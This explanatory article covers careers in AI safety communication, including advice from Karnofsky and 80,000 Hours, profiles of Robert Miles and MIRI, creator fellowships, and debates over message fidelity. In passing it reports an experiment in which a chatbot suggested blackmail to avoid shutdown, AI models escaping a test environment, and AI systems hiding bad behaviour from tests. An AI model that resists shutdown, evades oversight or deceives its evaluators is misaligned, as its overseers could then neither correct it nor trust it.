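# Communications and public outreach as a career in AI safety

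## What communicators in AI safety do and how people enter the work

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Part of it is direct research, meaning technical or policy work on how the risks arise or how to reduce them. Communicators explain what researchers have found or argued to people who won't read the papers, such as voters, legislators' staff or teenagers on TikTok. Some are newspaper reporters, while others run YouTube channels, write books or handle the press for a research group.

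Communicators in AI safety often explain existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. They also often cover more ordinary topics, and some creators talk mainly about jobs.

Some people move between research and communication. Jeffrey Ladish was a security engineer at the AI company Anthropic until 2022, when he left to research how AI systems can evade human control, and he founded the non-profit Palisade Research. A couple of years later, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, Ladish decided that such research was plentiful and that the field needed people to explain it. He has since appeared in a viral video with Senator Bernie Sanders and in the trailer for a documentary.

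### Karnofsky's communicator aptitude

Much of the career advice in this area goes back to a June 2021 post by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky was writing for longtermists, people who give great weight to how the far future goes. Advice for them tended to start from a cause and a role within it. Karnofsky argued that luck largely decides whether such a role is open, so many people never find out whether they would have been good at it. He proposed starting instead from aptitudes, skills that a person can build in many jobs, inside or well outside the field, and apply to a cause later.

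One of these is the communicator aptitude, which is skill at conveying well-grounded ideas to a particular audience. Karnofsky distinguished it from the research aptitudes, which aim at reaching correct conclusions rather than better explaining other people's. His examples are Kelsey Piper and the other journalists at Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox; Brian Christian, who wrote *The Alignment Problem*, a popular book about AI; the podcasters Julia Galef and Rob Wiblin; and think-tank staff who put ideas into terms that policymakers find compelling.

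Karnofsky advises would-be communicators to first ask what type of person they understand and talk to better than most longtermists do. They should then take nearly any job that involves communicating with those people and getting regular feedback, whether or not the subject is AI. On this view, a few years at a trade magazine for nurses is good preparation for someone who wants to reach nurses. Knowledge of AI safety matters too, but it can come later. Blogging, tweeting and podcasting also count as practice, though Karnofsky warns that one unintentionally offensive post can damage a person's prospects for years.

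The test of progress is how successful someone is by the ordinary standards of their communications career. Building a following independently is another clear sign of promise. Karnofsky thought people could get a fairly good sense of how they measure up within two to three years.

This test is attractive because you can take it before anyone in AI safety hires you. However, newspapers promote reporters for their stories and video platforms reward watch time, and neither checks whether the audience came away with an accurate idea. Someone could do very well on the test and still be bad at explaining AI risk.

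Karnofsky also put corporate communications and public relations in a separate category, organisation-building, with finance and human resources. In that category, the evidence of progress is raises, promotions and enthusiastic references from impressive colleagues. So a press officer and a YouTuber would look for quite different signs of progress, though both might call themselves AI safety communicators.

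### The advice from 80,000 Hours

The careers charity 80,000 Hours asks almost the same question about progress, but also divides the career into stages. In its *Communicating ideas*, a content creator first learns a medium, usually on a small scale, then builds an audience, and only then concentrates on promoting the most important ideas. While building an audience, the creator aims for reach and credibility and leaves impact for later. Once established, a creator might give 20% of their time to socially valuable projects.

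In this account, volume matters a lot, and somebody who blogs once a month without making progress should look for a way to write far more. Audience size matters less than one might expect, because a small audience can be the right one. Viktor Zhdanov, who lobbied the World Health Organization to begin eradicating smallpox, had to persuade only an assembly of delegates, and the proposal passed by two votes.

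For people two to four years in, 80,000 Hours offers these marks of promise, which it calls extremely rough:

- on YouTube, often getting 100,000 views per video (on TikTok, 100,000 likes)
- for a podcast, over 1,000 subscribers and 3,000 downloads for a typical episode
- for a blogger, a newsletter with over 5,000 subscribers
- on Twitter, 10,000 followers
- for a writer aiming at mainstream outlets, work in more than two major publications

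These benchmarks are demanding, especially the one for video, since fewer than 1% of YouTube channels have 100,000 subscribers. But missing one benchmark need not mean failure. Liron Shapira hosts *Doom Debates*, an interview show about AI risk. In a February 2026 talk, *Why I Started Doom Debates*, Shapira (2026) said the show's newsletter had about a thousand subscribers after a year and a half, and its newsletter-hosted podcast got a few hundred listens per episode. Both figures are well below the benchmarks, but the show is mainly on YouTube, and viewers' donations were already helping to pay for a studio and a full-time producer.

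People can look for signs that the work suits them before they start. 80,000 Hours suggests that someone who can write or make videos for a few hours a day, and finish some of what they start, is doing well. It helps to consume a lot of the chosen medium and to feel motivated when people see the work. Social skills also help, but there are many exceptions, and awkward people can write excellent blogs.

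Two newer career reviews from the same charity keep the order of steps but differ on where the jobs are. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety advocacy* treats shaping public opinion as one branch of a wider trade that includes lobbying, coalition-building and organising volunteers. It rates the career "sometimes recommended", depending on personal fit, meaning how well someone is likely to do in it compared with their other options. It gives readers who are not ready to apply the familiar advice to spend a year as a journalist, public relations specialist or legislative staffer first. Its new emphasis is that advocates should know which people they want to act and what they want them to do, which is a stricter requirement than building an audience and finding a use for it later.

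The other review, 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, which Gertler published in April 2026, classes public communications projects as fieldbuilding, alongside training fellowships and shared offices. The charity's AI career paths therefore divide communications work between advocacy and fieldbuilding, with journalism on a separate list.

### Robert Miles

The best-known example of the career is Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety but did not set out to do so. As a computer science undergraduate at the University of Nottingham, he came to believe that human-level AI would probably arrive within his lifetime and would not go well by default. Solving that problem seemed to require researchers, so he started a PhD to become one.

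While a student, Miles also began appearing on Computerphile, a YouTube channel about computing, where he sometimes talked about AI safety, which academic computer scientists then largely ignored. The videos did well. In *Rob Miles, Top AI Safety Educator*, Shapira dates Miles's decision to leave his PhD for communication to 2011, but Miles describes a more gradual change in the same interview. He noticed that other people explained technical ideas badly for no good reason, and took this as evidence that he was good at explaining them. He had also had a lot of practice from long hours answering strangers' questions on Reddit, where he could see what confused or bored them.

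He told Shapira that when he finally started his own channel, it was no risk at all. He mentioned it on Computerphile, and it had a thousand subscribers before it had a thousand views.

Miles said in Clearer Thinking's *AI Safety and Solutions* (2021) that his income came from Patreon, a site where fans pay creators directly, and from the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker. He recalled paying for the early videos himself, first asking for grants in about 2018, and then receiving around $40,000 for a year.

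Miles wants each video to be the best on its subject, because he sees no reason to make one if he would recommend somebody else's instead. So he works slowly, abandons videos halfway through and publishes irregularly. YouTube's system favours regular uploads, and 80,000 Hours tells beginners to be prolific. Miles could ignore both because his patrons and grant-makers didn't pay him by the view and he started with an audience. A beginner without that funding or audience would be unwise to copy his release schedule.

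According to AGI Show's *Education & advocacy for AI safety w/ Rob Miles*, Miles's channel had 145,000 subscribers by November 2023, and its top video had about 600,000 views. While disputing an estimate of his cost-effectiveness, Miles later put the channel's total watch time at about 773,000 hours and said his AI videos on Computerphile had received roughly 1.6 million more. If that is right, about two-thirds of the viewing time was on Computerphile, which belongs to someone else.

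Miles also narrates for another channel, Rational Animations. By August 2025 his interests had shifted a little. He told Shapira that technical questions still interested him most but were possibly no longer the most useful to cover, since more now depended on what people chose to do. He felt motivated to make videos rebutting bad arguments he kept hearing.

### AISafety.info

Miles worried that viewers enjoyed his videos and then went back to their lives, with almost no next step to take. In response, in about 2021, he created a group on the chat service Discord, at first only for Patreon supporters, and a bot named Stampy.

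As Miles explained to Clearer Thinking, the bot picked a question from the comments under his videos every few hours and posted it to the group. Members discussed it and someone drafted an answer. Others could put stamps on the draft, and once it had enough, the bot posted it as a YouTube reply. A member's stamps counted for more if that member's own answers had earned many stamps, especially from people whose stamps also counted for a lot. Each member's score therefore depended on other members' scores, but a computer could find them all by solving a system of linear equations, much as Google's early search engine ranked pages by links from other highly ranked pages. Miles fixed his own score at one, and the other scores were set relative to it.

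The project grew into AISafety.info, a website of linked questions and answers. When it announced its soft launch, the site had 280 answers online and hundreds more in draft. Volunteers built the site, and small teams of paid editors had spent two three-month fellowships improving the text. Grants of about $46,000 and $54,000 paid for writing fellowships, according to Manifund's *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI*. According to its page *What is this site about?*, the site covers only the danger of human extinction from future AI that acts against its makers' intentions, and aims to inform people, not to advocate any particular policy.

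AISafety.info's finances look poor. Its undated appeal, *Keep Stampy Alive*, describes a skeleton crew that had cut spending from about $12,000 a month to $6,000. The appeal had raised $395 of its $40,000 goal, enough for about two days at the lower rate. The team still hoped to finish an improved chatbot and a video with Miles. With more money, it wanted to make short videos and translate articles.

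AISafety.info has a section that gives career advice. As AI risk reached the news, the usual sources of advice were getting more requests than they could handle, so the site published a set of answers to the question "How can I help?" Readers start with a general answer and follow links at the bottom of each page to advice more specific to their situation.

AISafety.info's *How can I work on public AI safety outreach?* says that the field has historically been very cautious about publicity, possibly too cautious, for fear of making a bad first impression. Now that the public has formed a first impression, further outreach can only replace it with a better-informed or worse-informed one. Bad outreach can still do net harm, and the article says that some people should not do this work.

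For those who go ahead, the quality bar depends on the format. A video should meet Miles's standard and be the best on its topic in at least one respect or for at least one audience. A podcast just has to be quite good, and a talk can be less polished still. The site doesn't explain this ranking, but a plausible reason is that a video competes for years with every other video on its subject, while a talk competes only with other events that evening.

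AISafety.info recommends starting with low-profile projects, asking trusted people for criticism, and moving to more visible work only if things go well. This conflicts slightly with the advice to publish as much as possible, though a beginner can do both by publishing often to a small audience. The site also notes a shortage of material in languages other than English, such as Chinese and Russian. Its article *How can I work on AI safety outreach in academia* warns that people who want to address academics need to understand the alignment problem (how to get AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) deeply enough to respond usefully when an expert challenges them.

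### Three ways in

The Tarbell Fellowship, a one-year programme for journalists and subject-matter experts who want to cover AI, is the clearest way in for someone who wants a salary and an editor. According to Tarbell Center's *Fellowship*, fellows in 2027–28 take a full-time remote course in AI and journalism from June, meet for a week in August, and then work as reporters in a newsroom from September to May. Past hosts include CBS News, *TIME* and *MIT Technology Review*. Fellows earn $75,000 to $120,000, depending on experience and the cost of living. Senior fellows, who need at least seven years' professional experience and a strong record, earn $115,000 to $135,000.

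Selection takes about half a year. Applications closed on 22 November 2026, and candidates then complete a work test and interview with Tarbell and with newsrooms before the final choice in late March. The placements are in London, Hong Kong and five American cities, and some continue for a second year. Tarbell warns that visa sponsorship is uncommon. It presents the programme as training in journalism, while 80,000 Hours lists it among fellowships that help people build careers in AI safety. Critics dispute Tarbell's independence because of who funds it.

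The Frame Fellowship, a programme for independent creators, first ran in San Francisco from January to March 2026. The organisers chose 11 fellows from more than 150 applicants, according to *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*. An advance listing, *The Frame Fellowship*, advertised an eight-week programme with flights, housing, meals, a stipend and production resources. At least one accepted applicant still appealed on the funding site Manifund for help with travel, accommodation and living costs, so applicants have reason to ask what "fully funded" covers and when the money arrives.

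The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that, in return, 60% of what fellows made during the programme had to be about AI's impact on society, which could include workplace automation as well as catastrophe. The group produced over 260 pieces, around three per person per week.

Few of these people came from AI safety. In their introductions to Shapira, one described building autonomous ships for the US Navy, another reviewing books for an audience hostile to anything about AI, and a third leaving global newsrooms to publish on her own platforms. Janet Oganah, a former lawyer who posts about work as JatGPT, had made 247 videos in 233 days. One fellow ran a channel in French and another planned to start with Germany, which partly addresses the language gap that AISafety.info describes. Karnofsky's advice to start from an audience one already understands fits most of them.

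Frame's second round ran for ten weeks, from 7 September to 15 November 2026, because the first fellows had found eight weeks too short. Frame accepted 14 people from hundreds of applicants. The biographies in *Meet the Fellows* suggest a high bar, as the fellows include a former CNBC correspondent, a two-time winner at the Cannes Lions advertising awards and the founder of a media company with over a million subscribers. A beginner may have had better odds at Plz Don't Kill Us, a looser camp in Berkeley in July 2026. Nearly 60 creators attended, many of them first-timers, according to Transformer's *Plz Don’t Kill Us*. They lived rent-free and could post about almost anything, but had to leave if they missed a day's video.

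Creators' income after the fellowship is less settled. According to Frame's organisers, around 60% of its first fellows found further funding, contracts or partnerships. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, has backed 30 content projects, and according to The Philadelphia Inquirer its application form mentions plans to spend $100,000 a month. Other creators take sponsorship from campaign groups or ask their viewers to pay. None of these arrangements comes with a salary scale, and Shapira put stamina first among the things a creator needs.

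The remaining option is a staff job. 80,000 Hours describes a communications adviser as the public voice of an advocacy group, who turns research and policy positions into messages for journalists, lawmakers and the public. There are also senior posts. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and advocacy non-profit, has advertised for a full-time, on-site *Head of Public Engagement / Communications* in San Francisco. Frame is now also a way into staff work, since six of its 14 second-round fellows were to work with existing organisations, including CAIS.

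Employers want experience in communications, journalism, public relations or politics, and an existing audience helps. Advocates told 80,000 Hours that applicants sometimes overestimate how much technical expertise they need. But the market is still small, and a newcomer without relevant experience may struggle to find a full-time job. People who need to see quick results, or who would resent tailoring their message to audiences that share only some of their views, probably would not enjoy the work.

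## The case for more communicators

People who want more communicators in AI safety give three main reasons. First, one communicator can bring several other people into the work. Second, researchers have produced more findings than anyone has explained to the public. Third, research may not succeed in time, in which case somebody has to persuade governments to slow AI down. These reasons are independent, so a person who expects researchers to solve the technical problems with time to spare should reject the third but could still accept the first.

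### Leverage

According to 80,000 Hours, someone who persuades two people to support an issue may do twice as much good as they would by working on it alone. Ideas also tend to last once they spread, so the benefit can continue after the communicator stops.

"Twice" is right if both recruits are as able as the recruiter, put in as much time, and would not have joined the field anyway. Suppose Ana could spend ten years on AI safety research but makes videos instead. Her videos lead two equally able viewers to spend ten years each in research instead of in advertising. The field gets twenty years of research instead of ten.

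Now suppose that one viewer had already decided to enter the field, and Ana's videos only brought him in a year early. The other would have stayed in advertising without them, but gets half as much done each year as Ana would have. Ana's counterfactual effect, meaning the research that would not have happened without her videos, is one year from the first viewer and the equivalent of five from the second. She gave up ten years of her own research to add those six. Her channel would still look like a success, since both viewers might sincerely thank her for their careers.

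For any communicator, the calculation is the number of recruits, times their average ability relative to the communicator's, times the share of their work that would not have happened otherwise. Communication beats research only if the result is above one. If recruits are half as able as Ana on average and half their work would have happened anyway, she would have to recruit more than four people.

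Recruits also need someone to pay them. In a May 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, the 80,000 Hours co-founder Benjamin Todd said that METR, which evaluates AI models, had about 30 potentially valuable projects but enough staff for only one or two a quarter. So there is work for new researchers, but Todd gave this as a reason to donate. If money limits hiring, a new recruit may take a post that another applicant would have filled.

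Most of the people a communicator reaches won't change careers, but Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, argues that they can still influence policy if enough of them care. Large majorities in the US, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, he says, but they don't yet treat it as very important. If they did, he argues, politicians would act for fear of being blamed for a disaster that people had warned them about. Wiblin thinks the US government could easily stop the race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) if that were its top priority, because only a few thousand experts know how to pursue it and the hardware comes from a handful of factories.

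Ana's calculation doesn't apply to political influence. A million slightly more worried viewers could tip a close vote, or they could change nothing if politicians still hear more about petrol prices. The political effect might be much larger than anything Ana could achieve through recruitment, but it is much harder to predict.

Success in communication is very unequal, too. 80,000 Hours says that the best communicators influence millions of people while others struggle to persuade more than a few friends. Imagine that a hundred capable researchers try it, 99 recruit nobody, and one recruits 300 people. The average is three recruits each, which is better than Ana's two, yet 99 of the hundred should have stayed in research. A funder who backs all of them can rely on the average. Someone choosing a career needs evidence that they are unusually likely to be the exception. (Research careers are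 very unequal as well, so this is not a special objection to communication.)

80,000 Hours also argues that the work is neglected, because there is usually no commercial reason to spread socially important ideas. This was more convincing before AI became a popular subject. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the YouTuber Drew Spartz got 10 million views for a video about an Anthropic experiment. The video had flopped until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail in the company's paper. Alarming videos about AI clearly have a market, but careful communication is probably still neglected because it is harder to sell.

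### Plenty of findings, few explainers

Jeffrey Ladish turned from research to communication because he thought people who could explain findings were scarcer than the findings themselves. He had always meant his research at Palisade to help policymakers, and he switched more because he worried it went unheard than because he had lost interest in it. On a panel in Berkeley in 2026, he told a crowd of content creators that it would take "a bunch of people" to explain to the rest of the world what researchers there were working out.

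This argument is about what to add next. If legislators have not read the first forty good studies, a forty-first will change little, and someone who gets them to read three may change more. Research still matters on this view, and communicators depend on it. At the same event, the panellists said they find ideas for videos in research papers, including papers from AI companies they hope to see regulated.

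However, the argument requires that researchers already know enough for the public or legislators to act on. A legislator might ask which safety test the law should require before a company releases a model. If nobody has developed a reliable test, a better communicator can't supply one.

Knowing the research did not make Ladish good at explaining it. He said it took him some time to learn how to discuss extinction with people outside the field, who don't know terms such as "mesa-optimizer" (roughly, a trained AI system that pursues a goal of its own). He practised on strangers in bars, airports and Ubers. He found that people were usually happy to talk and wanted to hear more when he said plainly that everyone might die.

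Others in the field agree that explainers are scarce. Todd called communications "another huge bottleneck" after describing surveys in which many organisations reported a shortage of operations staff, but he didn't say whether the surveys had also found a shortage of communicators. A co-founder of the Frame Fellowship wrote in *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* that the field was "heavily talent bottlenecked" on people who can build an audience. The co-founder had seen this while running creator campaigns with groups such as CAIS. These people know the market well, but they also train, advise or work as communicators, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

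Communicators are scarce even though newcomers struggle to find jobs and more than 150 people applied for Frame's first 11 places. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, suggests an explanation in *AI safety comms work that I would be excited to see*. It says most AI safety organisations have no communications expertise of their own and worry that creators who don't know the field will mishandle their research. Communication is also a low priority for them, so they are reluctant to spend time vetting and managing creators. As a result, much of their work goes unexplained even while creators are looking for funding. More beginners would not solve this, because the field is short of people whom researchers trust and of employers who will make the effort to find them.

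### MIRI and the shortage of time

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) makes the argument from time, even though it was a technical research institute for many years. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to speed up the development of smarter-than-human AI. He soon decided that greater intelligence would not bring greater morality, and by about 2003 MIRI had turned to the alignment problem. It started a new research programme in 2017, but by the end of 2020 its leaders thought it had largely failed. In early 2024, MIRI announced that it would prioritise policy and communications over technical alignment research.

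MIRI argued that smarter-than-human AI may be only years away. In a poll in autumn 2023, its researchers gave a median estimate of nine years. MIRI thought alignment researchers were very unlikely to be ready by then, and that if companies built such systems anyway, the likely result would be human extinction. It concluded that humanity needs more time, which only governments can provide, by agreeing to halt the development of the most advanced AI worldwide.

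Legislators normally compromise, and MIRI thinks a compromise on AI would be too weak to keep anyone alive. It expects them to pass and enforce strong enough laws only if they really understand that misaligned AI would kill everyone, including their own children. Communicators could help them understand this. MIRI's more modest request is for an "off switch", the legal and technical preparations that would let governments stop AI development later if they chose to.

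MIRI thought that policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but that research was even less likely to. Its hopes for research had fallen, while the public had reacted better than it expected. For example, Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in *TIME* calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Someone who gives alignment research a decent chance, or who thinks that partial regulation would help a lot, has much less reason to follow MIRI. At least one person inside MIRI disagreed with the change, arguing that the institute was better suited to research and that government scientists and AI companies needed stronger technical evidence.

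Todd's argument from time requires less agreement with MIRI. He told Qureshi that AI may soon automate AI research, which could compress about five years of progress into one. A pause before that happens would need broad political support, since companies are unlikely to stop voluntarily. Someone can accept this and still think alignment research is going fairly well, as long as they believe researchers would use the extra time well.

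MIRI's communications strategy was aimed first at policymakers, their staff and the advisers they consult, especially advisers with experience in national security. MIRI also wanted to reach the general public, because elected politicians listen to voters, and technical experts, partly because they would hold its arguments to a high standard. It chose a blunt tone, and said that many people at other organisations agreed with it in private but watered down their views in public. MIRI decided against organising protests, building demonstrations of frightening AI capabilities, or trying to make Yudkowsky more famous.

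The first year went slowly. Howe's *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap* reports that the team began 2024 with two people and hired three more by the end of April. Yudkowsky appeared on *PBS News Hour*, and the team revived MIRI's newsletter. But journalists asked for somewhat fewer interviews than in 2023, the new website missed its launch dates, and some staff were disappointed by how little the team had written for the public.

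Writing was the hardest part. The team made many false starts in explaining upsetting and sometimes technical ideas to newcomers. Staff also disagreed about how those readers think. Senior staff knew the many ways clever, technical readers misunderstand MIRI's arguments, while the new writers had taught difficult subjects to more ordinary audiences. Each group often doubted the other's approach, and the team's manager concluded that this disagreement was a major obstacle to finishing anything.

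MIRI moved to communication because research was too slow, then spent most of a year hiring people and learning to write for the public, which is awkward for an argument based on urgency. Howe could list appearances and new staff, but could not say how many minds the team had changed. He described 2024 as a year for building capacity and said that in 2025 the team would publish sooner, even when not fully satisfied with the wording.

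MIRI had planned a short book for general readers, with a more detailed reference online. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, came out in September 2025. It gave interviewers a reason to discuss MIRI's views, and the YouTube star Hank Green hosted one of the authors on his personal channel. Green was not persuaded, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer that he takes all the points of view seriously but leans towards finding it "silly to think AI would kill us".

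By autumn 2026 MIRI's aim seemed more achievable. The heads of all four leading AI companies were publicly calling for a slowdown, according to Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, and more than 1,300 of their employees had asked the government to make one possible. AI had also become much more capable in the meantime, so it is hard to say how much MIRI or its book contributed. MIRI also thinks a slowdown is not enough, and governments have not agreed to the worldwide halt it wants.

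### Calls for writers and creators since 2023

In 2023 MIRI had too few spokespeople to meet the media's demand for interviews. In 2024 it was looking for writers. It wanted excellent communicators who used only valid arguments and shared its views, but it rarely found all of these qualities in one person. MIRI had the impression that it is easier to explain AI risk to a good writer than to explain good writing to someone who already agrees with MIRI.

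BlueDot would also rather help people who are already great at writing, producing, filming or editing move into AI safety than teach beginners to make content. Neither organisation offers data comparing the two routes, and Robert Miles took the opposite one, studying computer science before he became a YouTuber. But the preference is plausible, because BlueDot's course on AI strategy takes 25 hours, while 80,000 Hours allows two to four years for building a promising audience. A creator would need much more than 25 hours of study to answer an expert's objections, but could ask a researcher to check a script.

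If BlueDot and MIRI are right, more communication does not have to mean less research. A documentary editor who starts making films about AI probably would not have become an alignment researcher. The choice is difficult for people like Ana, who could do either well.

BlueDot's list of wanted projects also includes a lot of off-camera work. BlueDot suggests a studio that would make videos for AI safety organisations, perhaps funding some of the videos with profits from commercial clients. It also suggests an agency to handle sponsorship deals, contractors and legal work for creators, who spend much of their time keeping their projects running. It would also like shared filming spaces, a database of ideas and quotations, mentoring by experts, and grants that support an excellent creator for years. BlueDot gave creators over $200,000 in six months and hoped to triple that by the end of the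 year.

Some people want to expand AI safety communications much faster. One proposal is an online platform where tens of thousands of creators and journalists could read briefings checked by researchers and ask the researchers questions. A prototype exists, but it launched without funding. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* proposed paying twenty people to make content full-time for three months, on the grounds that a dollar spent on AI safety videos buys about two hours of viewing.

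The Future of Life Institute began funding creator projects in 2025. Its *Digital Media Accelerator* favours people who already have a following and would cover AI safety regularly. The programme's examples include a TikTok account for daily AI news and a newsletter explaining new research papers. Creators must disclose the support. In September 2026 the institute prioritised content about AI replacing people, harmful incidents and loss of control, and warned that decisions were taking longer than usual.

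It plans to spend $100,000 a month, which over a year would pay 10 to 16 Tarbell fellows. This is small compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars that, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, wealthy technology donors spent over the past decade urging elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously.

In October 2026 the Center for AI Safety (2026) announced that it had launched three initiatives in about a week to mobilise creators and the music industry, among others. That month Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) presented Team Human, a public campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down, in the center's newsletter, *AISN #83*. Visitors to the campaign's website can sign a short statement, which the center promised to deliver to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. The campaign calls for governments to track the specialised chips used for advanced AI and for an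 international watchdog modelled on the one for nuclear energy.

Team Human says that creators with a combined total of more than 300 million subscribers have signed. The science entertainer Mark Rober accounts for 83 million of these. Many people must subscribe to several of the channels, so the campaign's potential audience is much smaller than the total. Signing also doesn't oblige a creator to make a video. The signers have different worries. One cites AI models that escaped a test environment and hacked a company, another cites environmental harm, and a third cites misinformation. This variety helps Team Human attract a broad group of creators, but some of those creators' followers may hear little about existential risk.

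## The case for caution and for putting research first

Some people in AI safety have reservations about the push for more communicators because they think people who can do research should stay in it. Others worry that outreach will spread the wrong idea, or that audiences will stop trusting speakers once they learn who pays them.

### Research first

In *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, Karnofsky (2023) told readers that most of them could not become groundbreaking alignment researchers, but that they could help create a sense that "the people who can do this (mostly) should". He also thought outreach was important, and spent the rest of the essay calling for more and better communication.

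One reason to agree is that good researchers may be harder to replace than communicators. If Ana leaves a research post, her employer may have to hire somebody much weaker or leave the post empty. METR already had far more projects than people to run them. If she stays in research instead of making a video about the latest finding, another creator may well make one that week.

Communicators also need findings to explain. Drew Spartz could not have made his most famous video without Anthropic's experiment. It is probably easier to move from research to communication than from communication to research. Jeffrey Ladish could draw on years of technical work when he began talking to the public. Someone who has spent ten years on camera would struggle to get a research job.

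These points are strong for people with a real chance of doing excellent research, but much weaker for everyone else. 80,000 Hours, for example, would not advise the pop star Ariana Grande to retrain as an AI safety researcher. It would talk to her about which ideas might appeal to her fans. Communicators need some research to exist, but it doesn't follow that the next person to join the field should produce more of it, especially if Ladish is right that much of it goes unexplained.

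Some of the field's leaders seem to agree. In February 2026, the organisers of a meeting for leaders in work on existential risk asked attendees which areas most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy and policy were among the top answers. Only 15% of the 58 who answered chose technical safety research, which came tenth out of 14. But the guest list leaned towards one school of thought, and the question was about extra resources for whole areas, so someone could choose advocacy and still advise a gifted young researcher to stay in research.

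### Why the field avoided mass outreach

AI safety's old reluctance to seek publicity came partly from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that supplied many of the field's early donors and staff. The Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations, published an influential argument for caution, *The fidelity model of spreading ideas* (Vaughan, 2017). Fidelity here means how accurately an idea is passed on.

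Vaughan's main example was "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. The philosopher William MacAskill had written a 15-page journal paper on the idea, with careful arguments about, for example, who would take the job otherwise. He and others then explained a simpler version to the press. One resulting headline was "Join Wall Street. Save the world."

According to *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*, a channel's fidelity depends on how many ideas it can carry, how deeply it can explore them, how much feedback the speaker gets, and whether the setting makes people willing to change their minds. A political argument on Twitter does badly on all four, while a long private conversation does well. When fidelity is low, people may hear about an idea in a form they dislike, which makes them harder to win over later. The centre therefore became sceptical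 of mass media and preferred methods such as conferences.

The model doesn't include how much harm each misunderstanding does, as its author later acknowledged. If someone wrongly thinks that effective altruists all work in finance, the movement may lose a supporter, but a misunderstanding about AI could do much more harm.

Karnofsky's 2023 essay describes how outreach can backfire. Suppose you try to persuade a friend that AI could soon be very powerful and that building it too fast would be dangerous. The first point is easier to grasp, so your friend accepts it and misses the second. He then tries to make sure his own country builds powerful AI first, which makes the race slightly worse. Karnofsky wrote that he had seen something like this happen in several significant cases but that he should not give details, so readers can't check how often it happens or how much damage it did.

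He was therefore wary of messages that dwell on how important or imminent powerful AI is, at least when they appear on their own. He was also wary of calling AI dangerous without explaining how. People who don't understand the danger well may relax too early when the problems they have heard of seem to go away.

The messages he wanted to spread were more specific:

- Misaligned AI could threaten everyone, including the people who build it.
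- An AI system might behave well only because it has learned to hide its bad behaviour, so reassuring tests can mislead.
- Companies should have to show that a system is safe before they release it.
- Alignment research is valuable and interesting work.
- Companies and other institutions may need to act in unusual ways, such as putting safety ahead of profit.
- The world isn't ready for AI this powerful.

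The first of these is particularly useful because there is little reason to race if the winner dies too. Karnofsky worried most about national security officials, whom he thought especially keen to stay ahead of other countries. MIRI later chose people with national security experience as a main audience, but its message to them, that misaligned AI would kill everyone, was close to what Karnofsky had recommended.

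His standard for success was that the audience could hold a reasonable position in a detailed argument, not just repeat a slogan. He preferred repeated contact with people who already know the speaker over "viral blasts", though he made an exception for anyone skilled enough to put subtle ideas into a viral post.

There are good replies to this caution. The essay itself shows a drawback of high fidelity, since one reader complained that it relied on five or ten other essays, many of which relied on others. Another reader pointed out that simplifying an argument to its key points may give listeners a more accurate understanding of it. A third noted in January 2023 that everyone on LinkedIn was already seeing posts about ChatGPT, so he was unlikely to be the one who alerted somebody to AI's power. That reply is much stronger now. Karnofsky himself thought the world would probably be worse if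 nobody had tried to raise awareness.

ControlAI, a British campaign group, has tested a blunt message on politicians. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, recalls that some people warned the group about "downside risks" and told it to talk about current issues instead. Alfour thinks they were wrong. In little more than a year, the group briefed over 150 British lawmakers, and 112 supported its campaign, which openly discusses extinction and superintelligence. This is good evidence that talk of extinction doesn't put politicians off, but weaker evidence that it does no harm, because a count of supporters leaves out anyone who came away keener to win the AI race.

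Opponents also accuse communicators of provoking violence. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, the company's Chris Lehane blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers". The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that a blog account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That is weak evidence that the book caused the attack, and OpenAI has an obvious interest in making its critics look dangerous. Still, anyone who tells millions of people that they might all die should expect a few to react very badly, and choose their words with those people in mind.

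### "Blackmail" and "murder"

Spartz's switch from "blackmail" to "murder" shows how much one word can increase a video's reach. In the experiment behind the video, a chatbot had suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down.

Spartz based the new title on a detail buried in Anthropic's paper, but most people who scroll past a video see only its title. They would learn that an AI had something to do with murder, but not that researchers had set up an experiment.

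The change might still have been worthwhile. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 people would have watched under the old title and half would have understood the experiment, while 10 million watch under the new title and only 5% understand it. The number who understand rises from 50,000 to 500,000, but the number left with a muddled or exaggerated idea rises from 50,000 to 9.5 million. The new title is then worse if a muddled viewer does more than about a twentieth as much harm as a well-informed viewer does good.

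Karnofsky would see harm in a video that confuses viewers, because they might want their own side to build the dangerous AI first, or might dismiss the whole subject on learning that the video described an experiment. Someone who mainly wants voters to worry about AI may think the confusion does no harm. Ten million views can't settle this disagreement, because a view count doesn't measure whether people understood the video.

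More recently Spartz has moved towards stories, including some about how superhuman AI could take over the world. He told the Berkeley audience that telling stories about AI disaster evokes "the most primal caveman emotion". Stories can make an abstract danger concrete, as Karnofsky wanted. But a reader of Karnofsky's essay objected that people may mistake one concrete example of a route to disaster for the whole argument, and think the danger has passed once somebody blocks that route.

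### What to ask the audience to do

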